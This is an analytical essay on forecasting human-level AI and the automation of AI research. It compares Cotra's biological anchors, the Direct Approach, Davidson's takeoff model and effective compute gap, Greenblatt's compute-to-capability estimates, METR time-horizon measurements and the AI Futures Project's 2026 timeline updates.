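Biological anchors are hard to test before human-level AI arrives, because they give no predictions for anything short of it. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) raised this objection in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* and proposed an alternative, the Direct Approach, which starts from the measured performance of language models. Their central assumption is that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the human expert. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's.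 Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

The same reasoning applies to text. A language model's loss has one part that no amount of training can remove, because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word. The remaining part, D, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, and it shrinks as training compute grows. D also determines how quickly a judge can catch the model. Each token, a word or piece of a word, gives an ideal judge an amount of evidence that averages D. A human judge is slower by some factor s, so

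tokens needed ≈ constant × s ÷ D,

where the constant depends on how sure the judge has to be. Barnett and Besiroglu choose a length of text over which the model must pass, and solve for D. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the source of the Chinchilla rule, then gives the training compute at which a model would reach that D.

Neither input is well known. Barnett and Besiroglu put the judge's slowness between about 10 and 290, and the length of text between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens, or from an article to a book. Using the middle of each range and the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the formula gives around 10^35 FLOP, with an uncertainty of about seven OOMs in either direction. Under this scaling law, halving D takes about 90 times as much compute, so requiring the model to pass for twice as long adds almost two OOMs.

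Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as a soft upper bound, because a model can be very competent without resembling a person. A Go program, for example, can play superbly without playing like a human. However, the bound could be too low, because it extrapolates the scaling law many orders of magnitude beyond the data used to fit it. Published text may also leave out much of what a researcher needs to know, so a model might write convincing papers without being able to do the research they describe.

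Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which uses the method to forecast dates, warns that its outputs are not the authors' all-things-considered views. Barnett gave his own views in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. He thought 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound, and his central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms.

### How far developers had come by 2026

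Davidson's 2023 model also takes a training requirement as an input. His median in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, for AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He calls this "pretty large" and describes his probabilities in general as not robust. With a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, his estimate of the chance that AI goes from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year rises from about 25% to 40%.

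These figures can now be set against six years of progress. The largest published estimate of a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There are none for the closed models of 2026, which may have used more. Multiplying by six years of algorithmic gains at 3 and at 6 times a year gives

5 × 10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP

5 × 10^26 × 6^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Median (FLOP) | OOMs left at 3× a year | OOMs left at 6× a year |
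|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10^28 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 1.4 | Already passed |
| Cotra, combined | 10^35 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Davidson | 10^36 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

By Davidson's figure, human-level AI is still roughly 5 to 6 OOMs away. That is about as large as the entire gain in effective compute from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, to the lower of the two figures for 2026. Yet AI systems already do much of the research work in the leading laboratories, including most of the coding at Anthropic.

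Training runs so far are also evidence against the lowest estimates. Developers have exceeded the lifetime anchor's median by 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude without producing AI that can do everything, so the argument Cotra used in 2020 to rule out small compute requirements now rules out larger ones too.

### Why the remaining distance looks so long

Partial automation may come much earlier than full automation. According to John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), Davidson put 4 orders of magnitude between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, and another 2 between 1% and 20%. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, automating 20% of tasks takes 10^32 and automating 1% takes 10^30.

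The lower figure for 2026, 3.6 × 10^29, is below even the 1% mark, which is hard to believe when models write most of a laboratory's code. The higher figure is about two-thirds of the way from the 1% mark to the 20% mark in OOMs, which is easier to believe. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, and writing code is only one part of research.

A somewhat faster rate of algorithmic progress would remove most of the remaining conflict. If efficiency had risen 7.6-fold a year since 2020, the frontier would now be at 10^32, Davidson's 20% mark. That rate is below Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. The frontier would now be at 10^36 if efficiency had risen about 35-fold a year, which is within Ho's 80% interval, but then AI should already be able to do everything. The calculation also leaves out the compute that models use to reason before they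 answer. Developers began to exploit this around 2024, and it can improve a model's performance without more training compute.

Cotra's forecast undercounted algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares it with later data and finds that she was fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But she expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is threefold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150, or 2.2 OOMs. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's result on the compute needed to match AlexNet. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task nobody has achieved yet. She also warned that she had spent less time on this than on the other three main components of her model.

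According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual rate, so a forecaster could have been right about how much compute was needed and still wrong about the date by a decade. Cotra's original median was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In April 2026 she forecast that AI would surpass human researchers within about five years, though that forecast concerns AI research rather than the whole economy.

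There is more disagreement about whether the requirement itself was too high. Alexander largely defends it, arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the requirement is the hard part of the exercise and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The essay also agrees with Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that averaging plausible guesses doesn't help someone who has no idea which of them is relevant. The central value depended on Cotra's choice of six anchors and their weights, and Alexander allows that it may have been luck that the errors at the two ends roughly cancelled.

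The way current language models were trained is some evidence for a lower requirement. They learned mainly by predicting the next token, and METR's measurements show that they can now complete tasks that take people hours. The researchers who told Cotra that prediction would make up most of the training compute would have expected this. Alexander takes the same measurements to rule out Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, but Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a model that learns from short examples may still be able to do long tasks. If training mainly on prediction also works for the remaining tasks, the requirement should be closer to her short-horizon median of 10^31 than to 10^36. It may not work for tasks that take months and give little feedback along the way.

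Crox based a lower requirement on what AI could already do. He estimated that late-2024 systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then applied Davidson's distances from partial to full automation and got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's figure. This change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2032, and faster growth in compute and algorithms moved it to late 2028. At the 12-fold yearly growth he uses, two more years would bring frontier systems to about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, still about 3 OOMs below his requirement.

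The 2.5% is a guess, and Crox admits that it is hard to ground in data. Starting from 1% instead would raise the requirement only to about 5 × 10^32. The estimate is much more sensitive to the six OOMs that he takes from Davidson for the distance between 1% and full automation, because each OOM added to or removed from that distance changes the requirement by nearly one OOM. This version no longer bases the total on the human brain, and its reliability depends on the estimate of that distance.

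## The distance from partial to full automation

Crox took his six OOMs from Davidson. Four of them make up the effective compute gap (Davidson's "effective FLOP gap"), which is the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks rather than 20% of them.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts any part of a job as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or if the brain does it. For a plumber, that includes working out why a pipe is leaking but not turning the wrench. Each task's weight is the total pay that people earned while doing it in 2020, so an hour of work at $100 counts five times as much as an hour at $20.

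Davidson borrows Hans Moravec's picture of human tasks as a landscape and AI's abilities as a rising flood. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it. That distance is fairly short if the land is a gentle plain, but a few high mountains would make it much longer.

The 4 OOMs are Davidson's best guess within his range of about 1 to 8. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* put the median at 3 to 4 and use 3.5 in their main calculation. He considers this distance the most important and uncertain input to his forecast after the total training requirement.

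### Evidence from AI systems

As long as existing AI can't perform 20% of tasks, the gap between 20% and full automation must be smaller than the distance from existing AI to full automation. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 12 OOMs short of his requirement of 10^36 for full automation. He doubted that even 10^27 FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowered the upper limit on the gap to 9 OOMs. The frontier systems of 2026 are roughly 4.6 to 6.4 OOMs short of 10^36, so a gap of 8 OOMs is now possible only if AI passed the 20% mark some time ago or full automation requires well above 10^36 FLOP.

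A more direct estimate starts from how unevenly AI learns different kinds of work. AI does best where training data are plentiful, answers are easy to check, or memorising a lot helps. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks and found that models would pass 90% on the easiest benchmark about 4 to 5 OOMs of training compute before the hardest. Davidson reduced this to 3, partly because each OOM improves performance more under newer scaling laws. He then added 2, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while paid work varies much more. The resulting estimate of 5 OOMs combines an extrapolation with a large correction that is basically a guess.

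He also compares two models of similar size. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's first GPT model took about 10^19. If some jobs need the trial-and-error training that AlphaStar had, and others need only text prediction, the gap could exceed 4 OOMs. But the comparison covers only one pair of systems, and nobody knows which jobs would need training like AlphaStar's.

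Another way to estimate the distance is to consider a single kind of work, such as language tasks. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. Davidson's impression was that an AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which would be 5 OOMs, or 4 with better scaling laws. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 2.7 OOMs, so people can repeat the exercise with more capable models, though the result would still be an impression rather than a measurement.

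The figures for Go are firmer, but they cover only one game. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Covering that range therefore takes 4 to 9 doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. Starting near professional level, where people begin to earn money from the game, it takes only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. Because an economy involves many more tasks than playing Go, these figures are better read as lower bounds than as estimates.

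The argument from horizon length, the amount of experience in one training example, has held up the worst. If a model could learn 20% of tasks from ten-second examples but needed month-long examples for the rest, the gap would be more than 5 OOMs, because a month contains about 260,000 periods of ten seconds. Davidson gave the argument little weight at the time, and it has weakened further as models trained on next-token prediction have succeeded at tasks that take people hours.

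### Evidence from brains

A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which makes the human brain roughly ten times as powerful. Training an AI model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes 100 times the compute, so the step from chimpanzee to human corresponds to about 2 OOMs. The step is only about 1 OOM if one instead compares the computation each brain performs while the animal grows up, because both species learn for a similar length of time.

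This comparison measures the gap only if chimpanzees could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had selected them for office work. Davidson finds this plausible, but he also doesn't think it's crazy that suitably selected rats could do 20%. A rat's brain is about 2 orders of magnitude smaller than a human's, so the same reasoning would then give a gap of 4 to 6 orders of magnitude.

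Differences between people suggest a smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain might cause a gain of about 4.5 IQ points. Ten times the size is 24 such steps, so

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points.

That is the distance from an IQ of 45 to an IQ of 155, which he thinks would cover the gap. It again corresponds to 1 or 2 OOMs of training compute. If the range is instead 70 to 125, the estimate falls to between 0.5 and 1 OOM.

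This inference is very weak. It takes a relationship found among people whose brain sizes differ by perhaps 10 or 20% and applies it to a tenfold difference, and some of the correlation may come from health, age or genes that affect both brain size and intelligence. It also treats ability as a single scale. No one with an IQ of 45 can multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but a calculator can, even though it is far from being able to run a company. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with language models, which could already write coherent, well-spelled essays when they were still far from matching a person overall.

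### Why the estimate comes out at four

Another argument for a small gap is that jobs are hard to split up. An AI that can write a presentation from a suitably formatted plan saves little time if someone first has to make the plan in that format. Davidson illustrates this with 100 basic tasks, where each job requires 90 of them. Suppose a firm can't usefully automate part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI then learns the 100 tasks one by one in random order, almost no work is automated for a long time, and then partial and full automation of nearly all jobs arrive close together.

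Firms can reorganise work to avoid this problem, but under the definition of "readily" they have only a year to do so. Davidson gives the argument substantial weight but does not quantify it.

| Evidence | Davidson's best guess | Weight (1–5) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training requirement | Upper limit only | 5 | The total is itself very uncertain |
| Limits of existing AI | Upper limit only | 3 | Nobody has measured what share of tasks AI can do |
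| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 | Short training examples may be enough for long tasks |
| Differences between domains | About 5 OOMs | 4 | Benchmarks are a narrow sample of work |
| Progress within a domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 | Relies on impressions of GPT models and on one game |
| Animal brains | About 3 OOMs | 2 | Unclear which animal marks the 20% level |
| Differences between people | About 2–3 OOMs | 3 | Extrapolates far beyond the human range |
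| Difficulty of splitting jobs | Smaller gap | 4 | No numerical estimate |

Davidson's best guesses for brains are higher than the raw calculations because he allows for AI being much better at some tasks than others. If horizon length is counted as 5 OOMs, the weighted average of the five numerical estimates is about 4.2 OOMs, and the difficulty of splitting jobs lowers it slightly.

The average combines two kinds of evidence that disagree. Comparisons between AI systems suggest about 5 OOMs, while comparisons between brains suggest 1 or 2 before adjustment. The smaller estimates would be more plausible if AI improved at everything together, as a growing brain roughly does. AI progress has so far been very uneven, which favours the larger estimates.

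The estimated gap also depends on the total compute required for full automation. Davidson would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if the total were 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it were 10^38 or more. Anyone who lowers the total because AI has progressed faster than expected should therefore probably lower the gap too, which Crox did not do.

### How the simulation works

Davidson built a computer simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, to convert the gap into years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, chip research, and AI software research. Each combines human labour, capital, effective compute and the share of tasks that AI has automated.

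Each step of the simulation starts by calculating the share of tasks AI can perform from the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson had to choose how much effective compute is required for 20% and 100% of tasks, and he fills in the rest with what he calls a "pretty hacky" method. The code takes the gap between those two requirements and places the requirement for 50% of tasks four-sevenths of the way down from the 100% requirement. It extends the scale below 20% in similar proportions. The table shows the central case and how each level of automation affects yearly output.

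| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective compute needed (FLOP) | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 1.05–1.2× |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 1.1–1.4× |
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.25–2× |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 2–8× |
| 100% | 10^36 | Limited by capital and experiments |

The lower figure in the last column comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, everyone can spend twice as much time on the other half, and output doubles. In general, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the automated share. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy puts the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve at the cube of the lower figure, based on his guess about how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. The same multipliers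 apply to a year's research.

The model then updates investment. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate 6% of tasks. The number of software researchers then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and the number of chip researchers by 17% instead of 4%. Each year, developers also roughly triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, until that share reaches a cap. Automation makes the economy grow faster, which leaves more money for chips.

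Finally, the additional research effort produces better algorithms and cheaper computing. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on software research, and computing per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research. The training run in the next step uses these gains.

### Why the last OOMs go faster

Part of the acceleration comes from people spending more, and part from AI doing more of the research. In a simplified version of the model, Davidson writes

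research effort = L^(1−f) × C^f,

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If C grows at 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to the yearly growth of research effort. This exceeds the 25% growth in human researchers once f passes a quarter. Allowing for bottlenecks, Davidson thinks about 35% is more realistic. From then on, growth in AI labour contributes more than hiring does.

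Another toy calculation, in Davidson's summary, shows how much time this saves. Let x be the share of the distance still left, falling from 1 to 0, and let progress speed up in proportion to 1 ÷ x. Without AI help, crossing the last 0.8 takes 0.8 units of time. With it, the crossing takes

0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units,

so it is 2.5 times as fast. The full simulation gives about the same ratio. For the last half of the distance, the same formula gives a factor of four.

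In Davidson's central scenario, human investment alone would cross the 4 OOMs in about 12 years, compared with eight in his simpler calculation, which leaves out some delays. Automation shortens the 12 years to about five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, discarding and redrawing combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on AI software and chips. These gave a median gap of 3.3 OOMs and a crossing time of about four years, which fell to about three when he allowed for research being easier to automate than other work.

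The exact median is 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses a slightly different version, with a median of 3.6 years. The crossing takes less than a year mostly when the gap is small and developers can still greatly increase their share of the world's chips. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson's own median is three years, but his 80% range is wider, from about four months to 20 years.

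Some of these inputs are now out of date. In his central scenario, effective compute grows by 4 OOMs over the five years of acceleration, an average of 0.8 OOMs a year. Recent estimates suggest it was already growing faster than that, at 1.1 to 1.65 OOMs a year. His filter on existing AI would also no longer make sense in 2026, when AI systems write most of the code at a leading laboratory.

The way the model fills in the requirements also produces odd results. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while 20% of tasks still need 10^32. The gap widens from 4 to 7 OOMs, and the code then lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks by about one OOM, even though the evidence was not about easy tasks. As a result, investors in the model start rapidly increasing their spending earlier.

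A commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* reran the model with a total requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and suggested reducing the gap between partial and full automation to 2 orders of magnitude. In that run, the gap is small enough that AI goes from automating 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 to 32% in 2026.

### AI research and the wider economy

Davidson treats AI research as easier to automate than other work. He also expects laboratories to start using new systems sooner, because internal research tools face less regulation and don't need to be sold to customers. AI progress could therefore be much faster than before by the time the economy-wide gap begins.

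This produces two different crossing times. The 2.9-year median is for tasks in the economy. For research tasks, the median time from when AI can automate 20% of them to when it can automate 100% is 4.3 years. The research period is longer because it starts earlier, when AI is giving less help and progress is slower, so the longer median doesn't mean that full automation of research comes later.

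The size of the gap for AI research alone is less clear. The 2 OOMs that Davidson added for the variety of economic work seem too many for an activity that consists largely of programming, experiments and analysis on computers, which suggests a smaller gap. But AI laboratories are unusually good at rearranging their work around AI. They can get substantial help from a system that would be useless to most firms, so they reach the 20% mark earlier, which widens the gap to full automation. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its coding quickly and still need several more OOMs before AI can choose research directions as well as its best people.

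If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a larger gap means that AI starts to help earlier. In the model, full automation then arrives sooner, although the transition takes longer. In reality, whatever makes the last tasks hard might also slow the earlier stages, which could cancel the time saved.

### What one OOM buys in human ability

The percentage of tasks a system can automate is a poor guide to how good it is at any one of them. Ryan Greenblatt tries to address this in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He is mainly interested in what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, but his conversion of effective compute into capability also helps to interpret the gap between partial and full automation.

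A developer can use better algorithms to run more copies of a model, run them faster or make each one more capable. Greenblatt picks one plausible mixture, in which each order of magnitude (OOM) gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. For example, an AI equal to the 1,000th-best software engineer would become equal to the 50th-best.

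Greenblatt prefers to measure abilities beyond the human range in standard deviations, and estimates a gain of about 1.2 per OOM. In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the average ranks around 50,000th, someone three above ranks around 2,700th, and someone four above ranks around 63rd. The best person is about five above. Each standard deviation therefore improves a person's rank by a larger factor than the last. Greenblatt thinks rank may describe progress better around the level of top humans, where AI has historically advanced more slowly, and standard deviations may describe it better above that level.

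Greenblatt's estimate comes mostly from comparing successive OpenAI models. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5. On exams with known human results, its improvement ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Performance in competitive programming and mathematics improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and by about the same amount from o1 to o3. OpenAI reported ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, but the tenfold increase from o1-preview to o1 is Greenblatt's guess.

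Brains and board games again give different estimates. He gets 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM from the relationship between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero. He gives more weight to the language models because he expects automated research to continue their trend, at least initially. He says the 1.2 figure has "huge error bars".

Davidson's brain calculation fits 110 IQ points, a little over seven standard deviations, into 1 or 2 OOMs. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, they would take about 6 OOMs, and the narrower range of 55 points would take about 3. The comparison is inexact because Greenblatt also spends part of each OOM on copies and speed. Still, the evidence from human differences supports a small gap only if AI gains ability from scale at the brain's rate, and recent models seem to have gained it more slowly.

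Greenblatt also supposes, for illustration, that three standard deviations separate the median employee at an AI company from its few best researchers. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, a system that can replace the median employee would need another 2.5 OOMs to replace the best researchers, or about two years at the 1.2 OOMs a year he uses for recent progress.

The value of such improvements varies by field. The best AI researchers seem to accomplish far more than typical ones, so greater ability should keep helping at least up to the top of the human range. Greenblatt allows that returns could diminish sharply beyond that point.

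### Disputes about the measure

The economy keeps gaining new tasks, including some that AI creates, such as checking the work of AI agents. Davidson accepts this but fixes the weights at their 2020 values so that the measure doesn't change while AI improves. For AI research, this could date full automation too early, because AI might do everything that researchers did in 2020 while a laboratory still depended on people for newer work. Cotra's test of dismissing the technical staff avoids the problem because it doesn't need a list of tasks.

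The choice of 20% matters less because the acceleration in Davidson's simulations also appears when one counts back from full automation. The median time for algorithmic efficiency to double is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away and 0.2 years when it is one year away.

What AI "could readily perform" is harder to observe. In 2023, Davidson inferred from AI's market of only $10 billion to $100 billion a year that it could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. But revenue measures what customers have already bought, and organisations may take years to use what is available. Davidson concedes in the full report that measures of capability risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". He suggests instead asking how many remote workers it would take to replace AI's contribution, and timing how long that contribution takes to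 go from doubling total cognitive output to multiplying it by ten. A laboratory could come closer to testing this, though it would still have to estimate what its staff would achieve without AI.

The last tasks may also be much harder than the rest. Davidson estimates that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked on farms, using machines that were nowhere near able to do the remainder. His central scenario includes no such jump in difficulty. Going from 20% to 50% of tasks takes 1.7 OOMs and going from 50% to 100% takes 2.3, so each OOM automates slightly more of the economy after the halfway point than before it. If a few tasks, such as judging which research problems are worth a year's work, require several more OOMs, AI could be able to do 95% of the work for a long time before it can do all of it.

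Programs also took decades to go from amateur to world-champion level at chess and Go, which makes going from partial to full automation of the whole economy in three years look fast. Davidson replies that those programs received much less investment, had no help from AI systems doing research, and moved through the professional range more quickly.

Developers may also be able to compensate for a smaller training run by letting a model think for longer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that longer thinking could lower the training requirement for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, which would remove a large part of a 4 OOM gap. It works best when someone can tell which answer is right, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

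## Estimates from the length of tasks AI can complete

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is easier to measure than the share of tasks they can do. Many forecasters have therefore replaced training requirements with a calculation based on time horizons. If H is the time horizon of the best current systems, H* is the horizon at which AI research would count as automated, and d is the time that one doubling takes, then

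time left = d × log₂(H* ÷ H).

H and d come from measurements, but forecasters choose H* by judgement. They usually set it for automating coding or research inside an AI laboratory, rather than the whole economy.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the script from a list of four files, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and measured each task's length as the average time of those who succeeded.

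The researchers then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the system can handle. The system usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

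The seven-month doubling time comes from these measurements. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and found that the horizon had grown faster recently, doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Estimating h requires both tasks that the system completes and tasks that it fails, and METR was running out of tasks that the systems fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with this set of tasks.

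*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about one work-week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so the calculations below start from a 16-hour horizon and use four months per doubling.

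### Counting the doublings

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. At four months each, these take 28 months. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons and for 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the last two columns start from 3.2 hours, a fifth of 16.

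| Required horizon | Doublings, 50% success | Months | Doublings, 80% success | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 | 5.7 | 23 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 | 9.3 | 37 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 | 10.9 | 43 |

The months count from spring 2026. If we start instead from 40-hour tasks in autumn 2026, and task length doubles every 3.6 months, AI would complete tasks that take a work-year 20 months later. Both starting points give a date around the middle of 2028.

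A three-work-year task is 36 times as long as a work-month task, but AI would reach it only 21 months later because the length of tasks it can complete grows exponentially. The doubling time matters more. If it were seven months, as it used to be, AI would take 49 months to reach work-year tasks instead of 28.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, built time horizons into a larger simulation of AI progress. The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is Cotra's parity applied only to coding. The model originally derived the effective compute required to build an Automated Coder from the time horizon such an AI would need.

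In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median for that horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the simple calculation, this removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He also cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which shortens the forecast by about 14 months over the roughly nine doublings to a work-year. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, who uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

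That Kokotajlo could divide the requirement by three after seeing one good model shows how little the data constrain it. The group itself says it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement, and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, which gives

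5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI.

All three methods gave similar dates, and the medians were slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo took some comfort from the agreement. However, the same three people chose the parameters for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have favoured values that fit their existing views. A commenter raised a more basic objection to the uplift method, that AI could make engineers 20 times faster and still achieve nothing without them.

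A laboratory that has automated coding must still choose which experiments to run. The model treats skill at this choice, called research taste, separately, and Lifland guesses that the best researchers' taste is worth four times the median researcher's. As AI systems' taste improves, a laboratory learns more from each experiment. This leads to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

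Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts sharply in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at roughly twice its historical pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines of the group, had given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

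Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Running the full model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress gives a median of February 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations had that much speedup by November, so the February forecast depends on unusual combinations of parameters. Lifland and colleagues are still unsure why their model was wrong. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

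### From doublings to effective compute

To compare these forecasts with the earlier ones, the doublings need converting into OOMs. With the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, 0.454, one doubling of the horizon takes

2^(1 ÷ 0.454) ≈ 4.6 times as much effective compute,

or 0.66 OOMs. At 50% success, a work-month is then 2.2 OOMs away, a work-year 4.6 and three work-years 5.7. At 80% success, the distances are 3.8, 6.2 and 7.2 OOMs. Most of these are close to the 4.6 to 6.4 OOMs that separate 2026 systems from Davidson's requirement, even though he started from brains and the economy rather than from software tasks.

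By this conversion, a doubling every four months requires effective compute to grow by 2 OOMs a year, but estimates of actual growth run from 1.1 to 1.65 OOMs a year. At those rates, the 4.6 OOMs needed to reach work-year tasks would take 2.8 to 4.2 years instead of 28 months.

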